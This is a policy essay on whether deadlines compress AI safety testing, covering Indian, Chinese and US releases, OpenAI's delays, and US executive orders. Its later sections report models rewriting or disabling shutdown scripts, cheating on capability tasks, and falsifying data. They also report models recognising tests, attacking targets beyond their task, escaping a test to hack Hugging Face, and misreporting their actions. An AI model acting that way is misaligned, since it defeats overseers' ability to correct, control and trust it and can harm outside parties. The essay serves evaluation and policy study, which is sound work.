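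The date produced real reactors quickly, partly because the order asked for something companies could do quickly. The department weakened the rules at the same time, mainly because the administration already wanted lighter regulation. The date itself probably rushed the rewriting and put pressure on the reviewers, but the public record doesn't show whether any of them approved something they would otherwise have rejected.

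### What has come to light since July

Neither the Energy Department nor the press appears to have reported an accident at any of the new reactors by late November 2026. That month Oklo announced that the department had cleared Groves for unrestricted operation. Freedom Bunker counted seven new microreactor designs that had gone critical during the year, including two at a federal research centre in Nevada.

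Seven reactor start-ups without a serious problem are weak evidence of safety. If each had carried a one-in-three chance of such a problem, all seven would still have gone well about 6% of the time. The problems that worry critics most, such as overheating fuel or a theft of enriched uranium, are also unlikely to show up during a brief test at zero power. *First reactor reaches criticality under DOE’s nuclear pilot program* (Acharya, 2026) reports that the department nevertheless claimed Mark-0's test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely". Mark-0 had no equipment for removing heat, so its test can't confirm that a later model designed to run hot can operate safely. Antares has since taken Mark-0 apart to make room for its successor, which the company plans to run at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

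In KUNC's *Nuclear roots run deep in Atomic City, Idaho* (2026), published in August, Lyman said he still had "no confidence" in the department's oversight. Macfarlane is concerned about how the NRC will use the department's reviews. An agreement between the two agencies calls for faster commercial licensing of designs that the department has authorised and tested, and the NRC says it will build on a sound safety analysis rather than repeat it. If the department's reviewers missed a problem while rushing a single test reactor in the desert, the NRC could approve dozens of reactors with the same problem near towns and data centres.

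## State-backed AI programmes and the political calendar

While private companies hurried to start their reactors by the Fourth of July, the Energy Department had other presidential deadlines to meet for its AI science programme, the Genesis Mission. In the same year, the Indian government launched AI models at a summit it was hosting. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, would release a model to coincide with the annual meeting of China's parliament. The Pentagon told its AI office to get new commercial models to the military within 30 days of public release. These cases show how AI launches are already tied to political dates and how much the public learns about safety when they are, though none is a state AGI effort.

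| Programme | Date and occasion | What became available | Safety evidence that day | Safety evidence later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B and 105B, India | 18 February 2026, AI Impact Summit | A demonstration, then downloads from 6 March | None in the launch reports | An outline of the safety training, without test scores |
| Param2, India | 18 February 2026, the same summit | Downloads, in the government's repository by 13 March | None in the launch reports | None on its repository page |
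| EKA-1, Dhīr and Chariot-1, India | November 2026, no occasion named | New models under the same government programme | None in the launch reports | Too recent to judge |
| DeepSeek V4, China | Reportedly before 4 March 2026, parliamentary sessions | A preview on 24 April, the official V4 Pro on 12 August | None in the press reports of either release | An outside assessment on 26 November |
| Genesis Mission, United States | 21 August 2026, 270 days after the order | A science platform, on an unclear date | Unclear | Unclear |
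| Pentagon fielding target, United States | 30 days after each public release | Commercial models for military use, with unknown delays | Whatever each company had published | Unclear |

### India's summit launches

The Indian government planned its launches openly. Its IndiaAI Mission, a programme of about 104 billion rupees, had approved 12 teams to build language models in India. Less than a week before the five-day summit in New Delhi, *AI Impact Summit* (Aryan and Shinde, 2026) reported that the government would probably use the event to launch a model by Sarvam AI, a start-up in the programme. BharatGen, a government-supported project led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, was preparing its own model, Param2. Its principal investigator, Ganesh Ramakrishnan, said the summit would mark Param2's "go-live". These statements predate the summit, so the political timing is much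 better documented than for Soyuz 1.

The IT ministry also asked participating companies to carry out "extensive dry runs" of their products. These should reveal whether a chatbot freezes on stage, but probably not whether it will help someone forge an identity document.

On 18 February Sarvam unveiled two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, or weights. *India unveils 3 sovereign AI models at Delhi Summit* (Singh, 2026) describes the company's benchmark claims and a chatbot that held conversations in several Indian languages. The public couldn't yet download either model. *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (Open Source For You, 2026) dates the official rollout to 6 March, when Sarvam published the weights.

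BharatGen's launch is harder to date. According to CIO&Leader, the project said at the summit that it was releasing its models and documentation on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The entry for Param2 in AIKosh, the Indian government's repository, is dated 13 March, but the model may have been available for download elsewhere earlier.

Sarvam used the summit to announce and demonstrate, and took the step it couldn't reverse 16 days later. That left at most 11 working days in between, compared with the 20 that the European Commission's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. It isn't clear whether Sarvam did any testing in that time.

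Not every company in the programme released its model at the summit. In January, Fractal had shown the prime minister its plans for a large medical reasoning model, but its chief executive told Aryan and Shinde that he expected to release something later in the year. Sarvam may have scaled back its model slightly, since the plan described before the summit was for 120 billion parameters. But parameter count is a poor guide to a model's quality, and the earlier figure may have been approximate.

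### Why the summit may not be to blame for the missing tests

Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes training the models on safe answers to risky requests, including some specific to India. The company found difficult examples for this training through automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Outsiders can't tell from this description how well the safety work succeeded. The larger model's information page, *Sarvam-105B*, lists 15 benchmarks of knowledge, coding, reasoning and similar abilities, but none of safety.

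The launches in November suggest that the summit probably isn't the main reason official launches come without safety results. Early that month, the IndiaAI Mission released EKA-1, which its developer says it tailored to banking, finance and cybersecurity, and Dhīr, a pair of small models meant partly for defence and government. Neither IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026) nor its *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), about a launch on 26 November, mentions a summit or a safety evaluation. The second report also doesn't mention that 26 November is Constitution Day in India.

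In July 2026 the IT ministry published *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a set of free tests for language models in Indian conditions, and wrote that the infrastructure for measuring AI safety and fairness "remains almost entirely absent". This suggests a simpler reason, which is that the project had no tests to shorten.

The ministry tried its tests on five models with between 8 and 32 billion parameters, including Sarvam-M, an older Sarvam model. All five refused every harmful request in the multilingual safety test, which may mean that the models are safe or that the test is too easy to separate them. A second test covered India's digital public services, such as Aadhaar, the national identity system. A model had to refuse to help someone fake an Aadhaar check but still answer ordinary questions about enrolment. Scores ranged from 20% to 100%, so a perfect score on the first test did not guarantee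 a good one on the second.

The ministry tested five models but neither of those from the summit, although Sarvam's weights had been public for four months and the ministry was under no deadline by then. The larger model would have needed more computing power than the five it tested, but the omission is hard to justify for a flagship that the government had helped to launch.

The harm from Sarvam's release is probably small. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Sarvam reports 78.7% for its larger model and 80.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI had already published. An attacker would therefore have gained little from Sarvam's weights. The more likely danger is fraud in Indian languages, which Sarvam says its models handle much better than rival models do. The Indian case is good evidence that a government will schedule an AI launch for a summit, but it provides no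 evidence that the schedule shortened anyone's testing.

### DeepSeek V4 and a date that passed

DeepSeek is a private company, so its releases are weaker evidence about government projects than India's are. The claim that it timed the launch of its V4 model for just before the "two sessions", which began on 4 March, comes from a Financial Times report of 27 February 2026, which PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model* (2026) summarises. The newspaper cited two unnamed sources on the company's release plans. Even if the report was right, an official may not have asked for the date. A company might choose a week when the country is discussing national achievements simply to get attention.

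DeepSeek had not released V4 when the sessions ended. It released a preview on 24 April, 51 days after they opened, and AP (2026) reported the preview without giving a reason for the delay.

The new chips are a plausible cause of the delay. DeepSeek had built V4 to run partly on processors from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, instead of relying on the American company Nvidia. Getting a large model to run well on unfamiliar chips often takes longer than planned. DeepSeek may also have wanted better results before its model was compared with American ones. It said the preview still fell "marginally" short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

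There is little sign that DeepSeek delayed the release for extra safety testing, though that is another possible explanation. Outside testers later found the April version considerably less safe than the one that followed in August. DeepSeek may still have spent seven weeks on safety work in the spring, but that work would have been far from complete.

The company may also never have aimed for March. Some analysts had earlier expected V4 at the Lunar New Year in mid-February, so at least one prediction had already failed. The Financial Times' sources also expected a model that could generate pictures and video, which AP doesn't mention among the preview's abilities, so they may not have known the plans very well. If there was no March date, the episode is evidence only that people readily attribute a launch to politics. If DeepSeek did have a March date, the fact that it missed it suggests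 that nobody in government was able or determined to enforce it.

### An assessment 15 weeks after release

DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro late on 12 August. China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) reported only capability results. V4 Pro scored 87.9 on a test of computer tasks, just below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 88, and beat Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. After the June restrictions on Fable 5, early information on how well V4 Pro's safeguards worked would have been useful.

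The first detailed answer came 15 weeks later, in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek commissioned the assessment from Concordia, a Chinese AI safety organisation, for a fee agreed in advance, and had no right to revise or veto the findings. Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests. It tested the model through DeepSeek's online service, without access to the model's internal workings.

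Concordia judged V4 Pro's abilities less dangerous than those of the leading models in all five areas it examined, including cyberattacks and biological risks. This is more reassuring than the CyberGym score, though the two aren't directly comparable. V4 Pro could help people find and exploit security flaws, but it couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its safeguards were weaker, and when the testers kept adapting their prompts to get past them, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

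Concordia also tested whether V4 Pro would resist being switched off. Without guardrails (filters and other protections placed around the model), it rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running in 40% of relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. People who run an open model themselves can leave the guardrails out. Concordia warns that the model often seemed to recognise this kind of test, so the percentages may not match its behaviour in ordinary use.

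Other testers were much quicker. DeepSeek released a smaller model, V4.1 Flash-1017, on 17 October. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that received no money or special access from DeepSeek, finished testing it on 25 October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported the results on 28 October. Fangcun ran 34 evaluations, looking for behaviour such as exceeding the user's instructions and evading oversight. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. A developer could act on such a finding before release, for instance by adding that instruction to every conversation.

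DeepSeek may well have run its own safety tests before August. But the independent evidence came after millions of people could already use its models, and no known political date was responsible for the delay. AI companies have commercial reasons to release first and commission outside assessments afterwards, so researchers who looked only at politically timed launches might wrongly attribute an industry-wide habit to the political calendar.

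### What the Genesis Mission had to show, and when

President Trump signed the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) on 24 November 2025. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project and sets a series of deadlines for the energy secretary.

| Days after signing | Date | What the energy secretary had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific and technological challenges |
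| 90 | 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing resources available |
| 120 | 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to bring in more data securely |
| 240 | 22 July 2026 | Review robotic laboratories that AI could direct |
| 270 | 21 August 2026 | "Seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |

The last date fell 74 days before the midterm elections of 3 November, which is weak evidence of electoral timing. Trump set every deadline as a round number of days from his signature, and if the White House had wanted something to show voters, it would probably have chosen October. The reports on the other programmes here also contain no sign that anybody moved a release because of the midterms.

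The department did some of the work on time, or close to it. In February, FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* reported that the department had identified 26 challenges. Darío Gil, the official in charge, was preparing to present a "minimum viable product", the simplest version that works, but hadn't yet decided what form the demonstration would take. The department held a Genesis Mission Summit on 22 July (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the department had unveiled the platform by the mission's first anniversary. The article doesn't give the date or mention the August deadline, so it is unclear whether the department met that deadline.

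The order made the deadline easy to meet. It required the secretary only to "seek" to demonstrate the platform on a single challenge, and only as far as Congress provided money. If the department was running late, it could therefore narrow the milestone instead of cutting tests. Money was probably a tighter limit than time. Both chambers of Congress rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and Gil told FedScoop that funding was holding the mission back.

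### A science platform can still be dangerous

The Genesis Mission is too narrow to count as a state AGI effort. The order calls for a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for particular fields to speed up research. An AGI project would try to build one general system and would need far more money for training. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, note that the first demonstration was to use existing infrastructure, and that an executive order can't create new funding or legal powers. Gil complained that people focus too much on the AI, which he described as a tool "for science, for engineering".

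An AI system doesn't need to be general to cause serious harm. A model that is good only at biology might help someone make a dangerous pathogen. The order lists biotechnology among its priority fields, calls for AI agents that can plan and automate experiments, and directs the department to consider laboratories where robots would carry them out. It requires cybersecurity and careful vetting of users, but it doesn't require anyone to test the models for dangerous capabilities before scientists start using them.

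Gil said in February that his teams had built simulated AI attacks into their work "from day one" and improved their defences after each one. This should help to keep intruders out, but it doesn't show what an authorised user could do with the models. As with India's launches, there was a date and there are gaps in the safety evidence, but nothing links the gaps to the date.

A general-purpose frontier model may also run on the mission's platform, because companies have promised computing power and access to their own models as part of contributions worth $2.5 billion in total. The military plans to use the platform too.

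### The Pentagon's 30-day target

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War), sent its leaders a strategy memo on AI. He wrote that the military couldn't keep using models that were "months or years old". He directed the department's chief AI office to work with companies to set up a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and made this a primary criterion for buying models.

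Hegseth's memo (Department of War, 2026) requires the department to be able to deploy the latest models within 30 days. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* described a stricter rule, under which the models "must be deployed" in that time. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, keeps the memo's wording. An official could therefore hold back a worrying model without disobeying the memo, although doing so would go against its spirit.

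The 30 days run from each company's release, so the target isn't a politically timed milestone. It is more like the FDA's review deadlines, which start separately for each product. Thirty days is short for a fresh assessment, since the 20 business days in the European Commission's Code would take up 28 of them.

The Pentagon can draw on the tests that the company will usually have run for the model's public release, but soldiers may use the model for very different work. One of the memo's seven leading projects is to develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes, and no company's tests of a public chatbot would cover that. Hegseth also wants models free of company rules that limit lawful military uses. If a company removes some of a model's refusals to satisfy him, its earlier tests of those refusals no longer apply.

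In the memo, Hegseth also lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which the department must eliminate "blockers". He sets up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The board can therefore waive tests required only by the department's own policy, but not those required by law, such as tests for major weapons. The AI office must report every month on how fast the leading projects deploy AI, but the memo does not require a matching count of failures.

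Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI safety, alignment means making a system act as its developers intend. Hegseth doesn't define the word and may only have meant agreement between offices, but either way he is telling staff to favour speed when they are unsure.

A reasonable argument for faster clearance is that it would give soldiers newer models. If a company released a new version every 60 days and the Pentagon took 90 days to clear each one, soldiers would always be using a version between 90 and 150 days old. If clearance took 30 days, the version would be between 30 and 90 days old. Newer versions are sometimes safer as well as more capable, as Concordia found when it compared DeepSeek's August model with the one from April. A slow review would then leave people using the more dangerous model for longer. The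 argument is weaker when a new version adds abilities that nobody has tested in military use.

Little is known about how the target has worked in practice. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Such agreements make 30-day deployment possible, but they don't show how long any model took to reach the networks or whether anyone dropped a test to save time. The memo is direct evidence that a government told its staff to treat testing as a possible obstacle. Finding out whether they tested less as a result would require the department's test records for individual models, and many of those records are probably classified.

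## What frontier laboratories show about testing time

The Pentagon's test records may stay secret, but AI companies and the groups that test their models have published a good deal about how long testing took and which questions it left open. Although none of these companies was working towards an election or a national anniversary, the published records show what a developer loses by testing in a hurry. Testers on a state project would face many of the same problems.

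### From months to days, 2024–2025

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT, into one week. GPT-4o was the company's first big chance to apply a new protocol for catastrophic risks, but "we basically failed at the process," one person told the Post. The company's leaders had set a May launch date, and they invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

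A member of OpenAI's testing team called the timing "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed them and booked evaluators in several cities, so that work could start as soon as GPT-4o arrived. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for further safety work.

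The fallback was good planning, and a government could copy it by presenting an earlier, already tested model at a summit. But the team also had to warn the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on test results, that it would have little time to analyse them. A week can be enough to run the tests but not to work out what an odd result means. The staff who complained expected the model to pass, so the hurry may not have changed the decision.

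In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to run safety tests, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient. Greater efficiency may well explain some of the reduction, since software can now run tests that people once ran by hand.

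A former employee told the Financial Times that OpenAI tested checkpoints, versions saved before training ends, and called this bad practice. According to The Decoder, OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before that model's release, according to a copy of its post on Longterm Wiki.

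Testing an earlier checkpoint properly can be better than rushing through tests of the final version. Suppose the safety limit on a test of a dangerous skill is a score of 50%, and the remaining training usually adds ten points. A checkpoint that scores 20% would probably finish training well below the limit, but one that scores 45% could exceed it, so the team would have to test again. The last stages of training often teach a model to use tools and pursue long tasks, so they can add more than ten points.

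### What outside testers had in 2026

By 2026 some outside testers had much better access, though not always more time. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) both tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. OpenAI published their findings with the model in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). METR (2026) evaluated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. That summer METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

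| Testers and subject | Time they had | Version they saw | What they left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | The final version, and one METR calls "railfree" | Found no robust measure of ability; did little testing of alignment |
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | Three days, two of them with the model's written reasoning visible | Near-final | Said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way |
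| UK AISI, GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | Not stated | Was still studying whether the model acts differently when it notices a simulation |
| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI's monitoring system | 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each | The system as it stood on 21 July | Had not checked OpenAI's repairs |

Three days is far less than the 20 business days in the European Commission's Code. It is also surprisingly short given that OpenAI had just delayed Astra for several weeks to make it safer. Outside testers who want a near-final version have to wait until the developer has nearly finished, so even a generous schedule may leave them only the last few days.

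Apollo's results suggest that shortened testing leaves too little time for analysis. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. A team that can run one test 10,000 times in three days has enough trials but too little time to read them, work out why the model did what it did and design a better test. AISI's unfinished work was also a follow-up to a puzzling result.

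One remedy is to let evaluators start before the model is ready. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). People who already know the company's systems need less time to test a new model. But only METR had this much access. Other evaluators, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, did narrower reviews.

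### A measurement that ran from 11 hours to 270

METR's June report shows a problem that a later release date might not have solved. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives each model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

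GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate therefore depended on how METR scored the cheating.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
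| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The way evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three without cheating, cheats on four and fails three. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a horizon shorter than 16 hours. Counting it as success gives a rate of 70% and a longer horizon. Leaving out the four tasks gives three successes in six, or 50%, and a horizon of exactly 16 hours.

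Each way of scoring has something to be said for it. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task as set, but finding and exploiting a flaw in the test is itself a worrying skill. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its rivals, partly from the long-term trend in AI and partly from benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is plausible, though it relies on the developer's own figures, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. (METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions.)

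Another month with the same tasks would probably have produced more cheating and the same argument about scoring. METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and those take time to write before the model arrives. The difficulty seems to be growing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

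A range this wide also makes it easier for anyone with a release deadline to pick a favorable estimate. If a project had set its limit at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under METR's usual scoring rule and failed under the other two. Committing to a rule in advance wouldn't have helped here, because the usual rule also gave the lowest estimate.

### How OpenAI delayed its own models

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, meaning roughly that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It had also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an accident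 during testing in July. It held back a larger training run for future versions until 28 August, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026).

If OpenAI had released Astra in early August, without the extra weeks of testing, it would only have suspected that the model met the critical threshold. Astra got a perfect score on an existing test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts try the model against a hardened browser and operating system. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the threshold. Two days later it began a staged release, first to a limited set of organisations, and kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

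On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". These problems are related, because a model that works around obstacles to finish a task is also more likely to work around a restriction.

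Seven weeks later, on 17 November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. The next day, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said that each model now had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release to customers. It acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, and no outside group appears to have published tests of GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement, which was good timing for a company that wanted to look responsible. But shelving the model was probably expensive. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a "heated battle" for business customers with Anthropic, which was about to sell shares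 to the public. That makes the decision better evidence of caution than a promise to be careful would be.

Other companies didn't necessarily follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had delayed a stage of training to strengthen security and temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stopped releasing models in general.

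### If the date had belonged to a head of government

OpenAI could postpone GPT-6.1 Astra because October was its own target and the product would still be worth selling in November. If an upgrade earns the same amount every week for a year before something better replaces it, a seven-week delay loses about 13% of that income, and customers can keep paying for the old model during the delay. In the stopping model, very little of OpenAI's bonus expired in October, whereas a president would have lost the whole bonus tied to an anniversary.

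The company also had more reason to fear the harm than a politician near the end of a term would. After the July accident it faced angry partners, reporters and investigators, and it might have lost customers after another failure.

Jain could also take bad results to executives who had other products to sell, while the head of safety in a state project might have to take them to a head of government with nothing else to unveil.

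However, OpenAI's record doesn't show that companies are naturally patient, because it compressed GPT-4o's tests two years earlier and its stricter rules came after one of its tests had harmed somebody else. A state project preparing its first showpiece might never have had an accident to learn from. Governments don't always push for speed, either. OpenAI began the release of GPT-5.6 with a limited preview at the US government's request, according to its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

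A head of government would have one advantage over a company in a hurry, because summit audiences can rarely tell one version of a model from another. A leader without GPT-6.1 Astra could have shown GPT-6 Astra and impressed the audience almost as much.

### When a model recognises the test

More testing helps only if a model behaves in tests much as it would in use. Testers can partly check this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work, and in 9.6% of them Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Apollo's more artificial tests, Astra's rate was 41% to 51%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

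Apollo found 17 cases of falsified data in 10,000 runs, but this rate may understate how often the model falsifies data when it doesn't recognise a test. Suppose it behaves well whenever it does recognise one. If it recognised half of the runs as tests, it falsified data in 0.34% of the others, which is still rare. If it recognised 99%, it falsified data in 17 of the remaining 100. The written reasoning can't show which is closer to the truth, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. OpenAI found that Astra could do much more than earlier models without any written reasoning, and had more control over what it wrote.

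Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. That makes it less likely that Astra looked better only because it recognized more tests, although the comparison can't exclude tests that Astra recognized without mentioning them in its reasoning.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity problems in which internet access appeared to be open by accident. The model attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Astra sometimes noticed that the setting was fake. If it attacked only because it correctly judged that nothing was real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI was cautious about that explanation because,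 in earlier incidents, other companies' models had described real environments as simulated before overstepping their limits.

Extra time is therefore most useful for building tests that are harder for models to recognise as tests. OpenAI's continued tasks made some progress towards this. When OpenAI asked another model to tell the real record of a task from Astra's simulated one, that model chose the simulation as the real record 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would have been chosen 50% of the time. Teams have to build such tests well before the final version arrives, which is difficult in a project that leaves testing until the end.

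### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's staff didn't realise this until Hugging Face disclosed that unknown AI models had hacked it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic and Meta reported cases in which a contractor's mistake had left models under test connected to the internet. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports.

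A model can be more dangerous in a test than in the finished product. Testers often switch off its safeguards to see everything it can do, and they may give it very hard problems that reward unusual methods. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. Its evidence is its own later testing, but the claim is consistent with how such tests work.

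Longer testing therefore adds a risk that the stopping model left out. In the earlier example, going from 60 to 90 clean days lowered the residual risk from 1.8% to 0.7%. If that last month of testing carried a 2% chance of an equally serious accident, the project would be safer stopping at 60 days. Making the tests safer is a better answer, but it also takes time. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. A leader in a hurry might see that preparation as the easiest step to cut, since it produces no test results to report.

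Isolation can also make a test easier to recognise. A model that finds no working internet, or only crude copies of familiar websites, has good reason to suspect that it isn't dealing with real users. AISI avoided real harm by having other AI models imitate every outside system, but Astra sometimes noticed their mistakes. Building a test environment that is both isolated and convincing takes time before testing starts. If the release date is fixed, those weeks must come out of training or testing.

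## Who could delay a government AI release under present rules

OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because it owned the model and had chosen the release date. If a government owned a model and wanted it released by an anniversary, someone would need the legal power to make the government wait. By late 2026, the main AI rules in the United States, Britain, China and the European Union gave almost nobody that power, mostly because they were written with companies in mind.

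| Rule | Would it cover a model that the government built? | Who could use it to delay the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, United States | Unclear, since it addresses outside developers | Nobody, if the president objected |
| White House accord, United States | No, only the companies that signed | At most a company's board, if a company built the model |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Not a federal project, but perhaps a contractor | No state official could block a federal launch |
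| UK AI Security Institute's remit | Yes, if ministers let it test the model | Nobody, since it can only advise |
| China's rules on generative AI | Only if the public can use it | The internet regulator, which answers to the party leadership |
| EU AI Act | Not if its use is exclusively military or for national security | The European Commission, mainly after release |

### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

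President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump was due to sign a broader version on 21 May but held off because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and others in the technology industry. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* reports that the unsigned draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. The signed order gives it up to 30.

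Under the order, several agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models may choose to give the government early access. Because the test covers only cyber capabilities, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

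News reports differ on which release the 30 days precede. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) says public release, while Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says "any wider release". Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) follows the text of the order, which places the 30 days before the developer's planned release of the model "to other trusted partners". These partners are selected organisations that get early access, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

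The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners rather than before the public launch, which could add weeks for repairs. Suppose a developer gives the government a model on 1 March, gives it to trusted partners on 31 March and launches it to the public on 30 April. Under the order's wording, the 30 days end on 31 March, which leaves a month to fix anything the government finds. If the 30 days came before the public launch instead, they would end on launch day. A government that launched its own model straight to the public at a summit, without first giving it to partners, would lose the extra month.

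The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government one day would still comply with the order. Even the full 30 days would barely cover the Code of Practice's 20 business days.

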